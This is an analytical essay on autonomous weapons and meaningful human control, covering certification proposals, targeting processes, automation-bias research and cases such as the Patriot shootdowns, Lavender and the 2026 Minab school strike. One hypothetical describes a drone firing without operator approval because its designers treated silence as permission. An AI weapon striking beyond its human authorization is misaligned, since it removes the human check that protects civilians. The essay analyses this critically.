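For moving or newly appearing targets, Cummings would require proof that a weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target correctly, responding to new events and keeping within the rules of engagement. She admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test for this.

Manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them would both have to certify the weapon to international standards that do not yet exist, and prove that it had strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers had already tricked computer vision with altered street signs and fooled face recognition, and an enemy would have good reason to try the same with a weapon. The United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, and Cummings would end this protection, especially for autonomous weapons.

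She opposed a ban on the weapons themselves because it would rule out missiles that already hit buildings more accurately than pilots do, and it would not stop rogue actors. In 2017 she had also said that the guidance system of a missile on a drone may closely resemble one used to deliver packages, so a ban on one could affect the other.

Cummings argues that people would be obliged to use a weapon that met the standard. She imagines one that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts to where it will do less harm, which she says the same missile cannot do under human control today. She also recognises that leaders might put less effort into diplomacy if they had weapons this good, so she considers strategic certification as important as design certification.

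In 2019 Cummings held that no weapon relying on machine learning met the standard or would meet it soon, and that people must keep identifying dynamic targets. Both she and the campaigners would have opposed sending a learning-based weapon to hunt vehicles by itself that year. But she based her objection on the state of the technology, so better technology could change her answer, while many campaigners would still object to a weapon that had passed every test.

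Her scheme also needs institutions that can carry it out. In 2017 she warned that car and software companies were outspending the defence industry on research and hiring away the best roboticists, and she questioned whether defence companies could develop and test safe autonomous systems. In a more recent panel discussion reported by AFCEA, a defence communications and electronics association, she complained that no branch of the US government could evaluate safety-critical systems containing generative AI.

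### Problems within the argument

The Belgrade bombing is an awkward example to use in arguing that people should approve targets in advance. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, and the mistake came from what Cummings calls strategic certification. The people who chose and checked the target got it wrong even though they were not flying an aircraft or dodging missiles. Cummings acknowledges this and replies that "the line of accountability is quite clear". But she wants to take decisions away from pilots because pilots make mistakes, and knowing whom to blame afterwards does not reduce mistakes at headquarters.

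The case does support the narrower point that the crew was badly placed to discover the error. However, the crew of a weapon that sends back pictures may realise that the coordinates are wrong and steer it away. Cummings considers this check unreliable because the crew has so little time. Still, it would occasionally catch a mistake that would go uncorrected with a fire-and-forget missile.

A more recent strike raises the same difficulty with the Tomahawk, Cummings's own example of a weapon that works. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawks hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the dead at 175 or more and attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation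 that found at least 123 children were among the dead. Officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, the failure was again in choosing the target, and the missiles' accuracy did not prevent it.

The Minab strike also makes it harder to accept Cummings's claim that accountability is clear at the strategic level. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was still silent about the strike. A military may know exactly who approved a target without telling anyone else. Cummings's claim seems to be about the chain of command, where it may well be true, but the families of the dead have no access to that information.

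Planners may also lose the time that makes them better placed than pilots. Cummings assumes days or weeks of human analysis before a strike on a static target. According to Erfan, the military relied on an AI system at Minab for work that used to take human analysts hours. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports the same concern from a hearing in Washington that September. An official who has to approve hundreds of machine-generated targets in a day will be under the kind of pressure that Cummings considers dangerous in a cockpit.

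It is also doubtful that static targets always involve little uncertainty. They are easier for a weapon to hit, but may be no easier for people to certify. Cummings gives a good counterexample in a later paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqis put up a sign in English saying that a plant was a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant and said that the sign was a trick to hide a biological weapons facility, and people still disagree about what it was. Any modern missile could have found the plant, but Cummings says it took expert judgement to assess what went on inside. The embassy was also easy to hit, and the planners' mistake was about what was at those coordinates.

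The Tomahawk meets only part of Cummings's standard. She describes the missile as excellent at finding the building, but the standard also requires a better response to events, and she says that today's missile could not spot a child and divert. If workers unexpectedly stayed late at the ammunition warehouse, a pilot might notice the lights, but the missile could not. Cummings accepts the missile because the target is static and within the rules of engagement. This assumes that the conditions the official approved will still hold when the missile arrives, which is reasonable for an isolated depot at night but much less so for an office block in a city.

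### Is certification a form of control?

Cummings presents certification as an alternative to human control, but she also calls deciding in advance which targets to attack, and under what conditions, the "most meaningful form of human control". If so, a Tomahawk strike on an approved warehouse is under meaningful human control, and she disagrees with her opponents about when people should exercise that control. The ICRC also lets commanders judge an attack before launch, though only within tight limits.

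Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can control AI-enabled weapons in various ways, and that policymakers need a careful classification of these ways before they can write rules that reduce risk. On such a view, approving a target and approving a design could both count as control. But they may not be enough control, and the people who approve the design know nothing about the particular attack.

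Disagreement remains over how to allocate roles between people and AI. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would allocate them by what is at stake. AI would decide routine matters by itself and moderately risky ones under human supervision. In high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, AI would only support people, who would make the final decision. Cummings in 2019 allocated roles mainly by uncertainty. She would give a missile the final stage of destroying a building with people inside if the target is certain enough, although that decision is about as serious as a decision can be. Better test results would not persuade someone who reserves such decisions for people because lives depend on them.

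### Cummings's later writing and other proposals

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Cummings asks governments and other organisations to prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. Generative AI includes the large language models behind chatbots. The prohibition would last until engineers could model and predict "hallucinations", the false outputs of such systems. She now plots AI systems by how likely they are to hurt someone if they fail, as well as by how much their output varies when the input stays the same. She rates generative AI in weapons as the most dangerous use on both measures.

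This is consistent with her opposition to a ban in 2019, because both positions follow from the rule that nobody should use a weapon until testing has shown it to be good enough. She cites the 2019 essay and repeats that AI could succeed in an engagement with little uncertainty, such as striking a building on a sunny day. She still does not see human control as the remedy. She argues that putting a person in charge would not make a weapon with generative AI safe, because operators faced with many false outputs and little time would become overloaded and accept whatever the machine proposed.

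Some of her evidence is old. She relies heavily on studies of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In one of those studies, GPT-4 planned successfully in only about 12 per cent of attempts. But a lower error rate alone would not satisfy her, because she also wants engineers to be able to predict when a system will fail. Her examples from driverless cars show why. In March 2023 a Cruise driverless car drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, a kind of accident people had thought almost impossible. Its sensors had detected the bus, but the software had effectively filtered out the rear half.

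Cummings also describes a dilemma for her own proposal. Systems that learn from data cannot mature without real-world experience, but giving them that experience in combat is too dangerous. Military drones went through 30 years of development before the Predator first deployed in 1995, whereas generative AI reached the market without comparable military testing. Six years after proposing certification, she was still calling for the means to carry it out: a national research programme on hallucinations, a new science of testing and certification, and physical ranges where developers can expose systems to rare situations under controlled conditions.

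Certification also appears in two American proposals from 2026, though neither relies on it alone. Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026) makes it one of four pillars for the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Deveraux wrote for the Strategic Studies Institute, the US Army's think tank, so the idea is getting at least some attention inside the military. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement. The law would guarantee people a minimum time to decide and require certification when the military buys a weapon. ARI would add certification to human control over the attack, whereas Cummings offered it as a replacement.

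## The case for human judgement across the weapon's whole life

A third group of writers considers the choice between control and certification a false one. They argue that people make important decisions from the first line of code to the investigation after a strike, so a rule about any single moment leaves out most of them. These writers broadly agree on where to look for human judgement but differ on how much a person must have settled before a machine may attack.

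### A bomb released in the rain

The argument starts from how air forces already work. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, talked to more than fifty military practitioners, took targeting courses and observed exercises. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, she describes a routine night mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound with JDAMs, the type of GPS-guided bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

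Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommended mix of weapons. The pilot then finds the target by flying to the coordinates. Because of thick cloud and heavy rain, the pilot will typically not confirm the target by eye. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law, and may not need to ask permission in the air if the risk to civilians is low.

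Ekelhof thinks there are arguments both for and against saying this pilot has meaningful control. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue is much like firing whenever a light bulb comes on, but the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. She suggests asking instead how the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting decisions.

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, follows those decisions through NATO's targeting cycle. Before it begins, the alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. The cycle then has six phases, which often overlap:

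1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives.
2. Analysts study the enemy's systems, pick out possible targets and check the intelligence. Lawyers and other advisers review the candidates, and the commander decides which go on a prioritised list.
3. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns each target to a force.
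5. That force plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed into the next round.

People do much of the target selection in the second phase, before anyone has chosen a weapon, but debates about autonomous weapons concentrate on the fifth, when somebody fires. Machines could therefore take over part of that selection without any autonomous weapon. Ekelhof's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to sort drone video with AI at a time when analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the footage. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees, or labels someone as hostile, can shape the target list even if a person approves every entry. Ekelhof thinks such tools might increase human control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield, or might cause an unacceptable loss of control. The Minab school strike may have been a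 failure of this kind.

The F-16 mission shows that people can exercise real control over an attack even when the pilot sees nothing, but it is weaker support for autonomous weapons. Someone had studied the compound and its surroundings and approved an attack on it, and the bomb went to the coordinates they chose. With the radar-hunting drone, people may have decided only about a type of target, and even many such decisions are not a decision about a particular radar.

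Ekelhof's later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In the blog post, though, she thinks the concept could still help set the threshold of acceptable conduct, provided people apply it to the whole process.

Roff says much the same in *Magnifying human confusion*, published by CERL, a centre for ethics and law. She writes that "meaningful human control" always referred to processes and rules that people create before, during and after a war, never to physical control of a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute, people now apply the phrase to design and development too, since the operator gets involved late in the process. The camps therefore disagree less than their slogans imply, although Roff and Moyes still wanted a human judgement about each attack.

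### Judgement built in before launch

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends the argument to the people who build the weapon. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon systematically misidentify targets. Commanders then decide where, for how long and against what to use the weapon. Operators guide it, watch it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. On this view, a commander's limits on a mission can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

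In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, gives the example of a Reaper drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone, with one second left, fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because a planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas and developers had set the bounds of its behaviour. An operator's response may also depend on the wording on the screen, such as whether it gives a 95 per cent chance that the target is hostile or a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians.

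In this story, somebody had decided that the drone could treat silence as permission, which was a bad human judgement built into the weapon. Identifying the decisions people made before the strike helps investigators know where to look, but it does not make the strike any better. Trabucco explicitly declines to say that the stages together amount to meaningful human control. Just Security proposes that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when, which would at least expose a default like this one before anybody used it.

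### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks how a commander could be responsible for machines that act too fast to follow, so slowly that attention drifts, or in swarms too large to watch. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows an answer from medicine. In an advance care directive, patients record which treatments they want given or withheld if they later become unable to decide. In an *advance control directive*, a commander would record what an autonomous system may and may not do in situations the commander cannot supervise in real time.

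Before signing one, the commander would rehearse with the system in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol until a person could follow each decision. They would need to know when the system halts, reason about probabilities and think through complicated hypothetical cases. Devitt also applies the medical idea of informed consent. A patient's directive loses validity if doctors withheld important facts, and similarly, a commander who had incomplete information or signed under pressure could not bear full responsibility. The commander would answer for omissions too, for example if an autonomous vessel sailed past people on a stranded boat.

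Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation covers every possibility. She replies that militaries can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This deals with only part of the problem. If the enemy moves a radar beside a hospital after the commander signs, a machine that follows its instructions will carry out the wrong attack. The directive would need to include instructions about hospitals, and the machine would need to be able to recognise one.

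### Command in place of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. They want to replace "control" with "command" because close control depends on communications that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Their model is *mission command*, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates a mission's purpose, limits and desired result, and letting them work out how to achieve it.

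Devitt's directive would limit the machine to actions approved in advance. Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander delegate authority to the machine, which would then choose its own actions in line with the commander's intent. It could also divide its task and delegate the parts to other machines.

Their worked example is a rescue. A commander orders an unmanned vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital, to put concealment before speed and to report back if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour. Communications return partway through, and the commander approves the change. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, showing the initiative an officer would hope for in a human subordinate.

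Approval after the fact is much harder to accept for a weapon. A commander can sensibly approve a short delay afterwards, but approving a strike outside the permitted area cannot undo the deaths it caused. The Pentagon's 2023 directive instead requires weapons that cannot finish within their limits to break off or get further input. Hepworth and colleagues also say that their approach shapes the machine's decisions through constraints and preferences rather than trying to predict what it will do, because prediction may sometimes be impossible. A weapon controlled this way might well fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict.

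### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux is more concerned with what a commander must do when using the weapon. The Pentagon's directive explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development, but gives little guidance on when to launch one. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in it, and wants the Pentagon to define what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires before launch. Deveraux proposes a framework with four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

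One military organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be responsible for the doctrine for these weapons and run a course with classes and simulated missions. Soldiers who passed would receive a formal certification. Deveraux would let a division or joint task force authorise the launch of weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and would delegate that authority for less controversial weapons to a brigade or even a battalion. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, Deveraux would count that as enough human judgement to launch.

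Restrictions would include a few general prohibitions and a checklist for each mission that covers the flight path, the engagement area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may go without human contact. For accountability, units would have to report and investigate attacks on unintended targets. The Pentagon could also keep a database of mishaps, as it does for aviation accidents.

Deveraux would certify the people who plan and launch, whereas Cummings, in Technology and Society, would certify targets and machines. Deveraux's certificate is like a pilot's licence, which does not prevent a crash caused by a faulty aircraft, and Cummings's design certificate is like a finding that the aircraft is fit to fly. Deveraux leaves the testing of the machine to existing Pentagon rules, which do not require evidence that it outperforms people. The closest equivalent to Cummings's strategic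 certification in Deveraux's framework falls under authority and restrictions, where a commander approves the mission and its limits.

### A minefield in the air

In one of Deveraux's hypothetical missions, a commander creates an aerial minefield by sending loitering munitions to circle above a stretch of land and keep enemy armour out for a short but decisive period. The scenario assumes better targeting and swarm management than today's systems have. Unlike buried mines, the munitions can switch off to let friendly or neutral traffic through, and they leave no field of explosives behind.

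Certified operators help plan the mission at headquarters and, if they can, monitor the munitions from there. A published order authorises the minefield. The munitions may attack only armoured or tracked vehicles inside the boundary, which makes them much less likely to hit civilian traffic. If the enemy jams communications, or too few operators are available, the munitions continue without human monitoring. Those that find no target return to base, report for new instructions or destroy themselves in a designated area.

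These limits would prevent most mistaken attacks on farm lorries and family cars, but they would not protect a tank crew trying to surrender or an armoured ambulance built on the same tracked chassis. The accountability pillar is also weakest here. Deveraux acknowledges that attacks could happen without any human knowing, and suggests sending reconnaissance afterwards to see what the munitions hit. But people cannot investigate a strike they don't know about, and reconnaissance from the air may not reveal who was in the vehicle.

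In a second, more troubling version of the mission, the munitions watch a supply road and may attack if they see three or more vehicles together, or a bulk fuel carrier. An aid convoy or several families leaving a town could meet the first condition, and a tanker on its way to a hospital could meet the second. Elsewhere in the monograph, Deveraux suggests that policy might forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, which would probably prevent most attacks on this road. The planners could fully satisfy the pillars on certification and authority and still write a dangerous target description.

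### Does the requirement forbid anything?

Deveraux writes that "human beings are always in control" of these weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. The monograph recommends redefining the loop to include all of this, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". But if designing a weapon and giving it a mission is enough for control, every weapon is under human control, and requiring human control rules out none of them.

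Deveraux uses landmines as a precedent and quotes T. X. Hammes, a writer on future warfare, who points out that a person sets the weight that triggers a mine and chooses where to lay it. By that standard, human control extends even to a mine that kills a farmer twenty years after a war, and to a drone sent over a city for a month to attack anyone carrying a gun.

The objection is weaker against the other writers. Ekelhof keeps meaningful control as a possible threshold, and Trabucco does not treat the stages as adding up to such control. Devitt would require a commander to understand the system and its likely behaviour before signing, a requirement that a commander could fail to meet.

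Deveraux can reply that limits on area, time and target type would rule out the month over the city, whatever one says about control, and that an investigator could compare what the weapon did with what the order allowed. Deveraux cites a good example that the American delegation gave at the UN in 2018. If an autonomous weapon can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and the whole complex is a military objective, using the weapon is much like shelling the complex with artillery. People have judged the complex to be a lawful target, even if they have not judged each thing in it.

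The example works because the area is so small and well known. Confining a weapon to a whole province for three weeks also limits area and time, and confining it to "military radars" limits target type. The reply therefore needs a way to decide how tight the limits must be, and the idea of judgement across the weapon's life does not supply one. The ICRC supplies one by requiring that the commander be able to foresee the strikes the weapon might make and judge them at activation. Deveraux is reluctant to go that far. Deveraux grants that allowing attacks only on easily distinguished targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, could meet the most pressing international concerns, but says this would make the weapons less useful. Deveraux would instead leave most restrictions to commanders, mission by mission, so the requirement would forbid only what each commander chose to forbid.

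Approving a type of target is a meaningful decision when the weapon is tightly limited in area and time. According to Roff, Moyes made the individual attack the unit of control partly to set such limits, so that users could anticipate a weapon's effects. If the search area holds one known radar site and the drone has ten minutes, approving the type of target is almost the same as approving the target itself. This is no longer true if the drone spends nine hours over a fishing port, however well engineers designed it and the Army trained the staff who sent it.

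## Whether people can control a weapon at the moment of attack

The case for human control over each attack depends on the operator noticing when something is wrong and stopping the strike. Cummings doubts that people under pressure do this reliably. If she is right, putting a person in control of every strike would protect civilians much less than campaigners hope, and certification would look more attractive.

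Operators can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which can let a mistaken strike go ahead. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when there is good reason to rely on it, so an operator may fire at something the machine had correctly marked as harmless.

### Experiments with automated advice

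Cummings studied the problem in the early 2000s, when the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. Some would circle until a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher switching on its radar, and someone would have to choose which missile to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer's recommendation would help with that choice.

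The subjects were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, who had about an hour and a half of training and passed a quiz. Each student worked through two scenarios with a map and a printed table of missiles and targets, and circled the missile they would redirect. In one scenario the table also included an algorithm's ranking of the three candidate missiles. For half the students this ranking was wrong, because the researchers had given them intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

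With the ranking, students decided significantly faster (p < 0.001, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce) but not significantly more accurately (p = 0.222). More of them chose the wrong missile when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias and changed the design. The computer would still find which missiles could reach the target, a tedious search that people do badly, but would no longer recommend one.

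This evidence is fairly thin. The subjects were students with paper and pencil, and they chose between missiles without having to judge whether the target was lawful. Those with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to consider, so some of their mistakes may have come from a harder problem and not from trust in the computer. Cummings and Guerlain also describe a more useful comparison, an experiment by other researchers on pilots dealing with ice in flight. Pilots with correct advice did better than pilots with no advice, and pilots with wrong advice did worse than either group.

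*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

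Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

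But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so deferring to an algorithm may have been sensible. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often that reliance would get the wrong people killed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample, who took the same test. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could see the right answer, the civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. Where it was wrong, a statistical model puts the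 rates at about 18 per cent for civilians and 8 per cent for cadets. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because they count a person as following advice only if the person changed their answer. Their analysis includes 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of the easy rounds with AI advice, so many of these cadets had presumably given the right answer before the AI agreed with them. Those who kept that answer were counted as rejecting the advice.

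Two other recent experiments used military personnel and a more realistic task. Researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers, the lawyer Yahli Shereshevsky, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

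This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever a computer proposes, but the study only compared two sources of information. People could trust the machine less than an officer without checking either properly. Participants also had no commander waiting for the day's list. Shereshevsky describes it as a single study with clear limitations and says the findings call for caution.

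All of these experiments probably understate how much automation bias people would show at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a system get 500 targets right has more reason to relax before the 501st than a cadet has after ten rounds of mixed advice. This is a problem for anyone who, like ARI, wants both certification and control, because the better a weapon performs in its tests, the less human supervision is likely to add.

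Experiments on approval also miss choices that never reach the person approving. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends, with a workflow that narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice. Even a commander who carefully checks every target on the screen could remain unaware of what the software left out.

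### The Vincennes and the Patriot

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigation found, more narrowly, that the ship's equipment had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

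The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a contrasting case. The Patriot is an American system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to misidentify, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with instructions not to use automatic mode.

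In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic mode, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system and began to rely on it. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but nobody acted on it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew was allowed to fire in self-defence. Commanders then told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that people would get a second look before anything fired. But when radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, a battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the units were still in automatic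 mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three people.

An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. It also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because it thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls that judgement hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, in an organisation that believed the system was more reliable than it was. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw on Hawley and on the British defence ministry's accident report, also describe people and machines failing together in an organisation that defaulted to the automated settings.

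Hawley is more pessimistic than the board. The Army general in charge of air defence described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay alert through that. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in effect, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but he says that in practice people were satisfied with "a warm body" at the console.

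The second shootdown is a particularly good example of nominal control. Commanders had added a human decision, but the person making it did not understand, or did not remember, what would happen next. Nobody decided to fire by the standards of Horowitz and Scharre, who require decisions to be informed and conscious.

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence has gradually made this kind of arrangement normal. They catalogued 28 systems and examined well-known failures, including the Iran Air shootdown. They cite an estimate that at least 89 states operate air defences. In Bode's summary, decades of automation have little by little reduced meaningful human control in specific uses of force, and set a bad precedent for what states will accept as meaningful in future weapons. If so, a state's promise to keep its current level of human control may be worth very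 little.

Accidents show how control breaks down among real crews in real danger, which no experiment can do, but not how often, because nobody investigates when an operator cancels a mistaken engagement. Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* retells one of the few famous cases of a person catching an error, in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming missiles and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Many smaller catches may have gone unrecorded. Hawley does give a total for the Patriot in 2003, when two of the 11 engagements he counts as ballistic missile engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is a terrible rate, but it comes from one system in one short campaign.

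The two cases also call for opposite remedies. Teaching crews to trust their equipment might have saved Flight 655 but would not have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed to know when to trust their equipment, which is much harder to teach.

### Approving targets in Gaza

Most of the recent evidence from war concerns software that proposes targets to people, not weapons that attack by themselves. This evidence is still relevant because a person formally approves each target, and the question is how much control that approval gives them.

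Israel's Lavender system gives each Palestinian a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to NZ Herald. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described its use in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). Their anonymous intelligence sources said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The sources also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though the military did not attack everyone on it.

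The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. The NZ Herald, describing Israel's targeting software in general, reported that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

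These accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders have no logs that would settle the matter. But the explanation Kahn and colleagues prefer is not very reassuring. If commanders decide that a given score is good enough, a junior officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may be following policy, with no automation bias. This policy would also explain how Israeli personnel could be wary of AI in an experiment but approve its suggestions quickly in a war. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures requiring personnel to trust an algorithm too much would also be dangerous, and that senior officers would then be at fault.

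### The war against Iran

The United States used a similar system in its 2026 war against Iran. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Project Maven that Ekelhof discussed, combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and was key to how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

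On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this statement and describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. The two are compatible but in some tension, because if the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. Cooper's statement does not cover how long each decision takes or what the person deciding can see. Officials blamed the Minab school strike partly on too much reliance on AI, even though people had made the final decision.

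Shereshevsky worries about how fast AI can produce targets, even if every target is lawful. In his example, analysts working without AI find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. An officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. The law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany think AI could remove much of this restraint without anyone breaking a rule. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, and that it is an open question whether less AI would have reduced the destruction in a war as bitter as the one in Gaza.

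Gaza and Iran are not a clear win for Cummings, because the people approving these targets were doing what she calls strategic certification.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming has made it hard for pilots to control small attack drones at the moment of attack. A pilot flies the drone by watching video from its camera, and the radio link often fails as the drone gets close to the target and to enemy jammers. Developers have therefore added software for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone follows and hits it even if the link is lost.

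With such a drone, a person has seen the particular vehicle and chosen it, usually seconds before impact. That is much more control than a commander has when sending a radar-hunting weapon to patrol for hours, and the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. It resembles the missile that Cummings used to release from her F/A-18 before turning away. But once the pilot has chosen the target, nobody can abort the attack if a soldier climbs out of the vehicle with his hands up or the software switches to a car passing behind it.

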